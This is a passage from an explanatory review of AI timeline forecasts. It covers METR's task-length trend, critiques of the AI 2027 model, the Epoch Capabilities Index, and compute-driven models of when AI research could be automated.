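Lifland and his colleagues addressed this in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) by imagining a human coder who works 100 times as fast as normal. In the time an ordinary person would need, this coder could attempt a task 100 times. Even if each attempt had only a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is:

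1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

The result is above 80% at any task length, but the calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the coder can recognise a success. Both assumptions are doubtful for a long project with vague goals, where one misunderstanding could spoil every attempt.

Even if the horizon eventually becomes infinite, forecasters cannot tell from the argument when growth will speed up. Growth could stay exponential until agents can do year-long projects, in which case a forecast with a one-month milestone would be unaffected. Lifland expected a substantial effect to begin between weeks and months. His estimates of the difficulty of different doublings, based on his own coding experience, implied that each doubling from hours to weeks would take about 7% less effort than the last, and each doubling from weeks to years 30% less. He concluded that a constant 10% reduction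 was too aggressive for short tasks compared with long ones.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a detailed critique of the forecast, mainly of the time-horizon calculation. One objection was that the shape of the curve largely determined the result. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the superexponential curve reaches infinity after 45 months, at the end of 2028, whatever the starting horizon. The date would be the same even if AI systems in 2025 could manage only tasks of 15 nanoseconds.

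Lifland and his colleagues replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is. This deals with the nanosecond example, but the result still depends on the 10%, and they admitted that they had spent little time considering other curves. At the central doubling time, their choice gave a 40% to 45% chance to a curve that passes every possible milestone by the end of 2028.

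titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it reproduced METR's earlier measurements. The superexponential version fitted them poorly. The model also implied that researchers a few years earlier had worked more slowly with AI than they would have without it, which makes no sense.

Much of this came from an error in the code. In Lifland's version, AI made algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end. He had meant to interpolate the extra speed, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier. Halfway through, the two methods give:

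Intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

Actual: √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

The code therefore set the help from AI far too high in the middle years. Correcting it moved the median date nine months later. After the correction, the superexponential curve fitted the past well and the exponential one fitted worse. The group conceded that the good fit was partly luck, since nobody had checked it before publication.

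The most damaging objection was that METR's data could not determine the shape of the curve. titotal fitted two superexponential curves that matched the past about equally well. One projected an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other projected a horizon of a few months. Lifland and his colleagues agreed that many curves fit, and said they relied more on the conceptual arguments than on the apparent acceleration. The weight they gave to superexponential growth was therefore a judgment about how AI learns long tasks that METR's measurements did little to support or refute.

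titotal offered no alternative forecast and advised people to make plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. The group replied that people cannot avoid relying on some estimate. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is betting on what the next few decades will look like, and in the group's view a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

Lifland had already revised the model in May, after comments from another critic, Peter Johnson. Lifland accounted better for diminishing returns to research, which delayed the time-horizon median by 13 months. He also made superexponential growth less likely at first and more likely at longer horizons, which delayed the median by another five months.

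| Version, with Lifland's inputs | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| May 2025 | February 2029 | March 2030 |
| After all corrections | November 2029 | Not given |

In the time-horizon model, the corrections cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. They also moved the median 27 months later, a bigger change than the 22 months between the slow and fast trends in the one-month example. The group paid titotal and Johnson $500 each, withdrew one of its arguments for superexponential growth, and added a disclaimer that the forecast relies heavily on intuition. But it kept the disputed curve, and on reflection its members thought they should have given superexponential growth a probability of more than 45%. In December 2025, they replaced the whole calculation with the AI Futures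 Model, which ties the horizon to effective compute.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI progress was moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario.

### Greenblatt's forecast and wider use of the trend

Other forecasters used the trend without an elaborate simulation. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and about every 210 days over the longer term. He thought a single jump with OpenAI's o3 model might explain the faster pace, and he expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years.

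Greenblatt's milestone was 80% reliability on month-long tasks, at which point he thought automation might start to speed up AI research substantially. If task horizons doubled every 170 days, the milestone was four years away. He saw about a 25% chance of reaching it by the start of 2028, because that would require horizons to double every 96 days.

After this milestone, he expected it to take about two more years to automate research engineering completely, and another 3 to 18 months to automate all of AI research. Together, these estimates give a date between late 2031 and early 2033. Since the beginning of the year, he had lowered his probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

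He lengthened his timelines even though horizons grew faster that year than their historical average, because he had thought even faster growth was possible. Developers were training agents on many more tasks, and he had considered it plausible that the best model would have an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. One reader asked whether he was drawing too much from a single model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run.

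Greenblatt also disagreed with Kokotajlo about the shape of the curve. He gave a 10% to 15% chance that superexponential growth would make doublings twice as fast on average before agents reached his milestone, and put Kokotajlo's estimate at 35%. He argued that an exponential curve still fitted the data well, and that people seem to need different skills for a project of several months than for a week's work. He expected AI systems to acquire those general skills at even longer horizons than people do.

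By 2026, the trend was familiar well beyond this small group. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a podcast interview with METR's Beth Barnes about "the most important graph in AI right now". The *AI 2027* team still relied on the trend, acknowledging its flaws but calling it "the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation", according to gentic.news' *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding*. Kokotajlo's median forecast for that milestone had just moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, after coding agents improved faster than the team expected.

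The survey of the field by Sarma and colleagues, published by the research organisation RAND in April 2026, treats extending measured trends as one of four main quantitative methods, along with expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models. It recommends that governments track time horizons as one of several indicators. It also advises that if AI systems could complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, planners should reconsider any assumption that AGI is far away.

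The survey suggests that the measure had become respectable, but it is weaker evidence that the measure had replaced compute. Sarma and colleagues still describe compute-based models as increasingly influential and warn against relying on any single measure. They did not review the literature systematically, so their four categories do not show how many forecasters use each method.

Forecasters who accept METR's task-length trend can still expect AGI to be decades away if they doubt that benchmark results reveal much about progress towards it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks. But it attributes much of the difference between Lifland's dates and those of the AI company Mechanize to a disagreement about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards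 human-level AI.

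## Putting many benchmarks on one scale, 2024 to 2025

METR's trend came from a single collection of tasks, mostly in software. By 2025, researchers had also tested language models on dozens of other benchmarks, which forecasters could use to check METR's estimate of the pace of progress. Extrapolating from the scores on any one benchmark worked badly, so Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into a single scale.

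### Why single benchmarks made poor forecasting tools

A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line extended through past scores soon reaches an impossible value. Scores usually follow an S-shaped curve. They stay near zero while the test is too hard for every model, rise quickly, and flatten once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which leaves little time to observe a trend.

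A test also can't measure progress outside its range. GPT-2 was far more capable than the original GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in designing tests. Questions of about equal difficulty separate models of similar ability well, but only within a narrow range. Varying the difficulty widely extends the range but leaves few questions at each level, so the results are noisy.

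To forecast AI in 2030, a forecaster needs a test that will still be hard in 2030. Such a test may not exist yet, and if someone wrote one now, every current model would score close to zero, leaving no trend to extend.

### Predicting scores from compute

Some researchers tried to predict benchmark scores from training compute. In 2024, David Owen of Epoch AI studied models that spanned five orders of magnitude of compute. When he extrapolated by one order of magnitude on BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of difficult language tasks, his predictions of the average score were off by about 6 percentage points, and his predictions for individual tasks were off by an average of 18 points. Scores that had not yet begun to rise steeply were the hardest to predict, and forecasters often care about those most.

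The same year, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a few underlying factors accounted for most of the differences between models' benchmark scores. Within a family of similar models, these factors rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. The researchers could use simpler tests to predict how well stronger models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents.

Both results came mostly from checking methods against existing scores. In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues, including Marius Hobbhahn, forecast scores a year ahead. They expected the best agents to solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026, and agents with only basic scaffolding to solve 54%. The forecast was slightly too high for the best agents, whose top published score by then was about 81%, and much too low for the basic ones, which had passed 70%. The benchmark was also close to saturation by that point, so the same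 method was of little use for forecasting the following years.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

In late 2025, Epoch AI released the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score based on its benchmark results. The index drew on nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The calculation doesn't use compute, which developers increasingly keep secret, or release dates.

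The statistical model comes from exam research, like METR's:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function from METR's curve. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise as ability increases. METR could measure the difficulty of its tasks by timing people, but Epoch AI has to infer difficulty from the scores. A benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it, and a model counts as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks.

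This sounds circular, but overlapping results make it work. Suppose an old model and a middle one have taken an easy test, and the middle model and a new one have taken a hard test. Both tests have a slope of 0.1. Solving the formula for ability gives:

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

A model that scores 75% on a test is ln(3)/0.1, or about 11 points, above the test's difficulty, and one that scores 25% is about 11 points below it. If the old model scores 25% on the easy test and the middle model scores 75%, they are about 22 points apart. The middle and new models are also about 22 points apart if they score 25% and 75% on the hard test. Setting the middle model at 130 then puts the old model at about 108, the easy test at 119, the hard test at 141 and the new model at 152.

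| Model | Ability | Easy test (difficulty 119) | Hard test (difficulty 141) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 108 | 25% | Not taken (predicted 4%) |
| Middle | 130 | 75% | 25% |
| New | 152 | Not taken (predicted 96%) | 75% |

The new model is 44 points above the old one, although they have no benchmark in common. Testing both on either benchmark would not have helped much to compare them, because one of them would have scored near the minimum or maximum.

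The example assumes the slopes are known. If the hard test had a slope of 0.2, the same scores would put the new model only 11 points above the middle one. In practice, slopes vary a lot. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. The two are equally difficult on the index, but to go from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 35 points of ability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

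Epoch AI estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho and his co-authors used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so the comparison of old and new models depends heavily on the models in between. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

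A single ability score cannot describe a model completely. Claude models do better than their scores predict on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 results, the ability score explained 81% of the variation on average. The newest and hardest benchmarks have the least certain positions on the scale, because nearly every model is still on the flat lower part of the curve.

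### The faster trend from 2024

The best score on the index has risen at a roughly steady rate, except that the rate about doubled in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two connected lines to the scores of 17 models that each set a record between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the record rises by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The 90% interval for the speed-up is wide, from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison on resampled data, two lines fitted better than one about 80% to 90% of the time, depending on how heavily it penalised the extra complexity.

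Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) connected the change to reasoning models. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the record score among reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 among earlier kinds of models. The overall record rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the estimated break, so they seem too late to have caused it. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same problem for time horizons, which seem to have started growing faster in February or March of that year. The fitting method may explain much of this. On Epoch AI's separate trend lines, reasoning models start about 4.7 points above the others and gain 7.8 more points a year than the others do. The two lines would therefore meet 4.7/7.8, or 0.6,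 years before September 2024, which is around February. A method that forces the lines to connect would date the break months too early, even if reasoning models caused all of it. But this doesn't explain why several models without long reasoning also fit METR's faster trend.

### Agreement with time horizons

Kwa and colleagues had suspected a faster trend in 2024 but had too few models to be sure, so a similar change in the ECI was important evidence. The two measures are closely related. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted a conversion between them on about 60% of METR's models and tested it on the rest:

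time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Here C is the ability score before Epoch AI rescaled it, and GPT-5's C is 2.65. The conversion explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 62% for a typical single benchmark.

The conversion also makes it possible to compare the growth rates. In the paper's units, the best ability score rose by 0.352 a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 a year afterwards. The corresponding doubling times of the time horizon are:

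before: 12 × ln 2 / (3.69 × 0.352) ≈ 6.4 months

after: 12 × ln 2 / (3.69 × 0.689) ≈ 3.3 months

METR's own doubling times were about seven months over the long term and about four months for the models of 2024. Some agreement was inevitable, because the conversion is based on METR's data. But a linear conversion cannot create a change of pace, so the change must have been present in the benchmark scores.

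Extending the overall trend of 0.55 units a year to October 2028 gives a time horizon of about 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. METR's seven-month doubling trend would reach only about two work weeks by then.

One forecaster used the index this way in *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026. In METR's updated data, horizons appeared to be doubling every three and a half months, or growing tenfold a year. The forecaster worried that this reflected METR's focus on coding, but found that progress on the ECI had also become about twice as fast. The forecaster concluded that at least one of three things must be true: models could saturate these benchmarks without becoming AGI, the fast pace would soon end, or AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. The forecaster expected some slowdown but still gave a median of three years.

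Two measures with different tests and methods are less likely to share an error than two versions of the same test. But these two are only partly independent, because they cover many of the same models and both rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers to programming and math problems, which makes it easy to train models in these fields. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have accelerated in work that is harder to check.

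A measure based on WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converted the same benchmark into task lengths and found a steady doubling time of about five months, with no acceleration in 2024. That result is weaker evidence about task length than METR's, because the human times came from language models rather than timed experts.

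### Lewis's objection about units

In August 2026, Gregory Lewis's *General capability* challenged the idea that anyone can measure the pace of AI progress this way. Lewis argued that words such as "exponential" and "accelerating" need a scale with equal units. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same increase anywhere on the scale, but AI has no such unit. If one student gets six out of ten on a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would conclude that they are 50% better.

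The same progress can look very different on different scales. Suppose the best model's ECI score rises 13 points a year, close to the paper's average rate. With the conversion above, its time horizon grows about 7.6-fold a year. The last column shows its scores on a benchmark with a difficulty of 149.5 and a slope of 0.17.

| Year | ECI | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 10 minutes | 4% |
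| 1 | 143 | 76 minutes | 25% |
| 2 | 156 | 10 hours | 75% |
| 3 | 169 | 73 hours | 96% |

Progress is steady in the second column and exponential in the third. In the fourth, it accelerates and then stalls. All three columns rank the models in the same order, and Lewis argues that only this order is reliable.

He thinks taking time horizons literally leads to absurd conclusions. METR measured a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that one update would have added more capability than all earlier AI progress combined.

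The ECI has a different problem, because its units come from the logistic function. Epoch AI assumes that every benchmark follows this curve and that benchmarks differ only in difficulty and slope. Other curves fit about as well, and each would space the models differently. Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor issue, since the broad trend would look similar. Allowing each benchmark its own curve would be much more serious, because the data would then determine only the order of the models.

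He also suggested that new benchmarks may explain the 2024 acceleration by tilting the scale towards what the new models do best, which would make the agreement with METR much less impressive. Researchers design benchmarks to separate the models of their time, and from 2024 they introduced many tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. Lewis found that these newer benchmarks had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones.

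METR's collection could have a similar flaw, because it joins very short tasks to long ones. If a model's reliability on a single step rises from 95% to 98%, its success rate on one-step tasks rises by three points. On tasks with 20 steps that must all go right, its success rate rises from 36% (0.95^20) to 67% (0.98^20). Steady improvement would therefore seem to speed up as models moved from the short tasks to the long ones. The ECI and METR's trend would then agree because they have the same flaw.

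Lewis called this explanation of the ECI's bend "far from conclusive". One would also expect steeper slopes if the newer benchmarks separate models better and the index accounts for this correctly.

### Predictions that do not need equal units

Forecasters can use these measures to make predictions even though the units are a matter of convention. For example, someone might predict that agents will complete half of the month-long tasks in METR's collection by the end of 2028. Relabelling the axis does not affect whether this comes true. A straight line on the ECI or on a logarithmic plot of time horizons summarises many such predictions, and forecasters can judge the choice of scale by how accurate those predictions prove to be.

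Epoch AI used this approach in its April 2026 study, which fitted eight types of curve to earlier models' results and checked how well each predicted the following six months. On three of the four measures, curves that allowed for faster growth beat a single straight line, though several did about equally well. The claim that progress accelerated can therefore be tested by checking whether models reached certain scores sooner than the earlier trend implied. The September trend predicts that a record-setting model will score about 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176.

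According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a forecast made with this method in September 2024 would have been only slightly too low over the next year, even though reasoning models, a large surprise, appeared just afterward.

Lewis accepts that a measure can be useful for prediction without having meaningful units. Football analysts, for example, can find statistics that predict who will win without agreeing on what makes one player twice as good as another. But predicting test scores correctly would not rule out his explanation for the 2024 acceleration. If the tests favour the skills that reasoning models have, a forecaster could get the next scores right and still overestimate progress in other work.

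Lewis also points out that extending a trend accurately does not test the forecaster's choice of threshold, whether in compute or in task length. He prefers economic indicators, because nobody needs a conversion formula to see why a doubling of unemployment would matter, but he admits the indicators may change too late to give much warning.

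## Compute as the driver of the task-length trend, late 2025 to 2026

METR's graph plots AI models' time horizons against their release dates. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) points out that the time axis stands in for several inputs that have grown exponentially, including compute, staff, data and investment. A forecaster cannot tell from the trend line what would happen to time horizons if this growth slowed.

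From late 2025, forecasters began to model inputs again, especially compute. They no longer needed to infer from the brain how much compute would be enough, because they could use METR's data to estimate how the length of tasks AI could complete had grown with compute.

### Why slower compute growth means slower horizon growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived a simple rule: if compute grows half as fast, so do time horizons. They start from two equations:

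Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F is whatever function connects effective compute to the horizon. The second equation comes from economic models of research and describes how quickly algorithms improve. E is the compute developers use for experiments, λ sets how much running more experiments helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

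The remaining steps use growth rates on a logarithmic scale, where the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts. If a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by ε%, then:

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This ratio stays constant only if its top and bottom grow equally fast, which gives:

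growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Algorithmic progress therefore settles at a fixed multiple of the growth in experimental compute. If that growth slows, algorithmic progress soon slows too, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments take constant shares of a developer's research compute, so both grow at the same rate, g:

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

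OpenAI's research compute and the time horizons of its models both grew at roughly constant exponential rates up to 2025, so the horizon's growth rate was a roughly fixed multiple of compute's. If that ratio holds, halving compute's growth rate would also halve the horizon's. For example, if compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, a seven-month doubling time for the horizon would become 14 months.

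Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute lengthens the horizon only 2.8-fold if algorithms stay the same. They take λ/β, about 0.95, from earlier research on OpenAI. With these values, compute contributes about equally to horizon growth through larger training runs and through the experiments that improve algorithms.

Steady trends alone cannot show that compute is the cause, since staff and investment also grew steadily over the same years. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with models of different sizes trained with nearly the same methods. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon should rise in a straight line with training compute, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the relevant variation across 30 results, and 95% after they corrected for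 how well each model's size matched its amount of training data.

This is modest support for the rule, because the researchers inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks and measured Llama's less carefully than METR normally would. The line also flattened slightly at the top, which means a slowdown would delay progress more. When the projection allowed for the flattening, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

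### How long the delays could be

A slowdown delays long horizons more than short ones, because more of the doublings needed to reach them come after it begins. Suppose horizons double every seven months until February 2028, three years after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and every 14 months after that.

| Milestone | Without a slowdown | With the slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work month at 50% success | Mid-2029 | Autumn 2030 | 1.3 years |
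| One work month at 80% success | Mid-2030 | Early 2033 | 2.5 years |
| One work year at 50% success | Mid-2031 | Late 2034 | 3.4 years |

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030 and assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper at its past rate. In this scenario, compute grows at about its historical pace until 2028 and then slows sharply. Compared with the simple extrapolation, a one-month horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029 at 50% success, and seven years later at 80% success. They describe the scenario as mainly illustrative, and it depends on one company's spending plans.

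Policymakers can use such a model to compare possible futures. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters answer conditional questions, such as how timelines would change with different levels of investment, because officials can't learn from a single probability how their decisions would change the outcome. A government considering limits on chip supply could put the resulting compute growth into the formula, but it couldn't do this with METR's trend line, which has no input for compute.

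The rule assumes that experimental compute is the only limit on algorithmic progress. If so, a company that added a million automated researchers but no chips would not progress any faster. This excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their forecast would no longer hold if such a process began.

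They also tried a version in which research staff matter and continue to grow 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slows horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But this version includes only human staff, so it still leaves out the possibility that better AI systems will do more of the research.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, includes this feedback. Like Cotra's model, it predicts that a milestone will arrive when effective compute reaches a required level. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues based that level on METR's graph, rather than on the brain as Cotra had. They related the 80% time horizon to effective compute, chose the horizon that an "automated coder" (an AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff) would need, and calculated the effective compute at which AI would reach it.

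As effective compute rises in the model, AI systems can do a larger share of the company's coding. Human and AI coders use experimental compute to run experiments, and neither coding labour nor experimental compute can fully replace the other. Coding labour also has diminishing returns, so at the default setting, quadrupling it only about doubles its effective amount.

The model multiplies the resulting amount of experimentation by "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The product is the total research effort, which improves algorithms. Better algorithms raise effective compute, so AI systems can do still more of the coding.

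The next milestone after the automated coder is a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human's research taste and can do all of the company's AI research. Research could then speed up further without extra chips, but only if research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. This happened in 38% of simulations with Lifland's settings. With his median settings, each doubling of research speed from better taste alone would take 20% longer than the last. Even without human researchers as a bottleneck, the company would usually need more compute to keep speeding up its research.

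In the first forecasts, the median date for an automated coder was late 2030 with Lifland's settings and 2029 with Kokotajlo's. Both forecasters then moved their personal medians later to allow for mistakes and influences outside the model, Lifland to mid-2032 and Kokotajlo to 2030. Lifland's 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085.

The new model's date for the superhuman coder of *AI 2027* was about five years later than the earlier time-horizon calculation's. Expecting slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, and including experimental compute, which the earlier calculation had left out, added about another. Expecting a smaller speedup from partly automated research added about two years. Updated estimates of the horizon trend and other inputs accounted for the rest.

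The new model still depends heavily on whether horizon doublings get easier. Suppose the 80% horizon has to double 12 times, from half an hour to a work year, and the first doubling takes six months. If effective compute grows steadily, the 12 doublings take six years if each requires the same progress, 3.6 years if each requires 10% less than the last, and 10.7 years if each requires 10% more.

Kokotajlo preferred superexponential growth on theoretical grounds. When he switched to exponential growth and left his other settings alone, his forecast for the automated coder moved from 2029 to 2034. The forecast was 2030 if he also assumed that horizons would keep doubling about every four months.

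### METR's model without time horizons

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this one setting could move the AI Futures Model's forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa, who wrote the note, suspected that the time horizon was too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the setting precisely. He thought measuring how much AI speeds up real work would give tighter estimates. His own model therefore leaves out time horizons, and it has eight parameters instead of 33.

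The model predicts f, the share of AI research and development that AI systems can do:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln H))

S is the efficiency of algorithms, C is compute and L is human research labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much difference extra labour and compute make, and β again sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. H is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work, v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute, and σ is the logistic function from METR's curve.

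The term L/(1 − f) describes people concentrating on the work that AI cannot do. If AI does 75% of the work, the staff can spend all their time on the remaining quarter and finish four times as fast. At 99%, they finish 100 times as fast. Kwa assumes that AI never does all the work, so people always limit the pace.

Even a hundredfold gain in labour has a limited effect, because research also needs compute. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, the exponent on labour (α) is about 0.2 and the exponent on compute (ζ) is about 0.7. A hundredfold gain in labour therefore makes research only about 2.5 times as fast (100^0.2). Two years of growth at 2.6-fold a year increase compute about 6.8-fold, which makes research about 3.8 times as fast (6.8^0.7).

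Kwa assumed that in January 2026 AI could do between 25% and 50% of the work and algorithms were becoming five times as efficient each year. He also assumed that compute would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. The median date for 99% automation was 2032.

The arithmetic is simple if growth stays constant. On the logistic curve, going from 37.5% to 99% automation means covering this distance:

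ln(0.99 / 0.01) − ln(0.375 / 0.625) ≈ 5.11

In the middle of Kwa's range, each unit of distance requires the natural logarithm of effective compute to rise by 2.85, which makes 14.6 in total. Effective compute grows 5 × 2.6, or 13-fold, each year:

14.6 / ln 13 ≈ 5.7 years

This calculation gives autumn 2031, about a year earlier than the full model, which includes slower compute growth after 2029. If algorithms improve only 2.7-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the calculation gives mid-2033.

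Kwa's date was most sensitive to how quickly ideas get harder to find and to how much progress it takes to automate more work. In his range for the second, going from 50% to 73% automation could take anywhere from 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. The date moved beyond 2036 only when both settings had unfavourable values. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before then, unless progress hit a wall or someone deliberately slowed it. By a wall, he meant that growth in compute and staff would slow around 2030 and companies would find no new methods worth spending on.

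That conclusion is stronger than the evidence behind it. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours and called its inputs educated guesses, based on other timeline models and on asking people. He could not easily test it on earlier years because AI did little of the research before 2025. Forecasters no longer have to decide what horizon is long enough, but they need to know how much research AI can already do, which is also hard to measure.

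| Model | Use of time horizons | Does AI speed up its own research? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | They are what the model forecasts | No | One-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 |
| AI Futures Model | They set the compute requirement | Yes | Automated coder in late 2030, with Lifland's settings |
| METR's simpler model | None | Yes, but people always limit the pace | 99% of AI research automated in 2032 |

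### How long compute can keep growing

All three forecasts include slower compute growth by around 2030. Growth in the AI chip market has already slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

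Leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the industry's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's rose about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. A developer can keep outgrowing the industry only by using a growing share of the world's chips. If its compute grows fourfold a year and the total grows 2.6-fold, its share rises by about half each year. A company that starts with a tenth of the total would have half in less than four years.

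After that, chip production would largely determine how fast compute grows. By Whitfill and colleagues' rule, a drop from fourfold to 2.5-fold compute growth would slow the growth of time horizons by a third, lengthening a seven-month doubling time to ten and a half months.

Money could run short sooner. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year. That is almost $40 billion a year, and three more years of the same growth would bring it to about $2.5 trillion a year.

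Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, so they also depend on what cloud companies can afford to build. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations that year. These five companies could borrow to keep building, but cash from their operations would no longer cover the full cost.

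Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. This conclusion is compatible with a slowdown around 2030, because the sums involved would be many times larger by then.

Electricity is another possible limit. AI already uses tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI needed about three times as much power capacity for each fourfold increase in compute, so better hardware saved only about a quarter of the power. If the world's AI compute grows 2.6-fold a year with the same savings, its electricity use will rise about 14-fold in four years, to hundreds of gigawatts. The largest sites do not seem to have reached a limit yet. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August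 2024.

Developers may also have to wait longer for each compute expansion, even with enough money and power. Whitfill and colleagues cite an argument by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI that increasing lead times will slow compute growth. If a tenfold expansion takes two years and each later one takes half a year longer than the last, annual growth falls from 3.2-fold to 2.5-fold during the next expansion and to 2.2-fold during the one after.

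Developers are also getting more out of each chip, a gain that measures of raw compute don't include. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. The price of a given level of performance has fallen even faster. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated that it fell five- to tenfold a year for leading models, and in September 2026 Epoch AI put the fall at 13-fold.

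These figures measure how quickly the price of existing abilities falls, so forecasters cannot use them as the rate of algorithmic progress in a compute model. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models. Lower prices still matter in the AI Futures Model because a company can then run more automated coders on the same chips.

### Progress without faster compute growth

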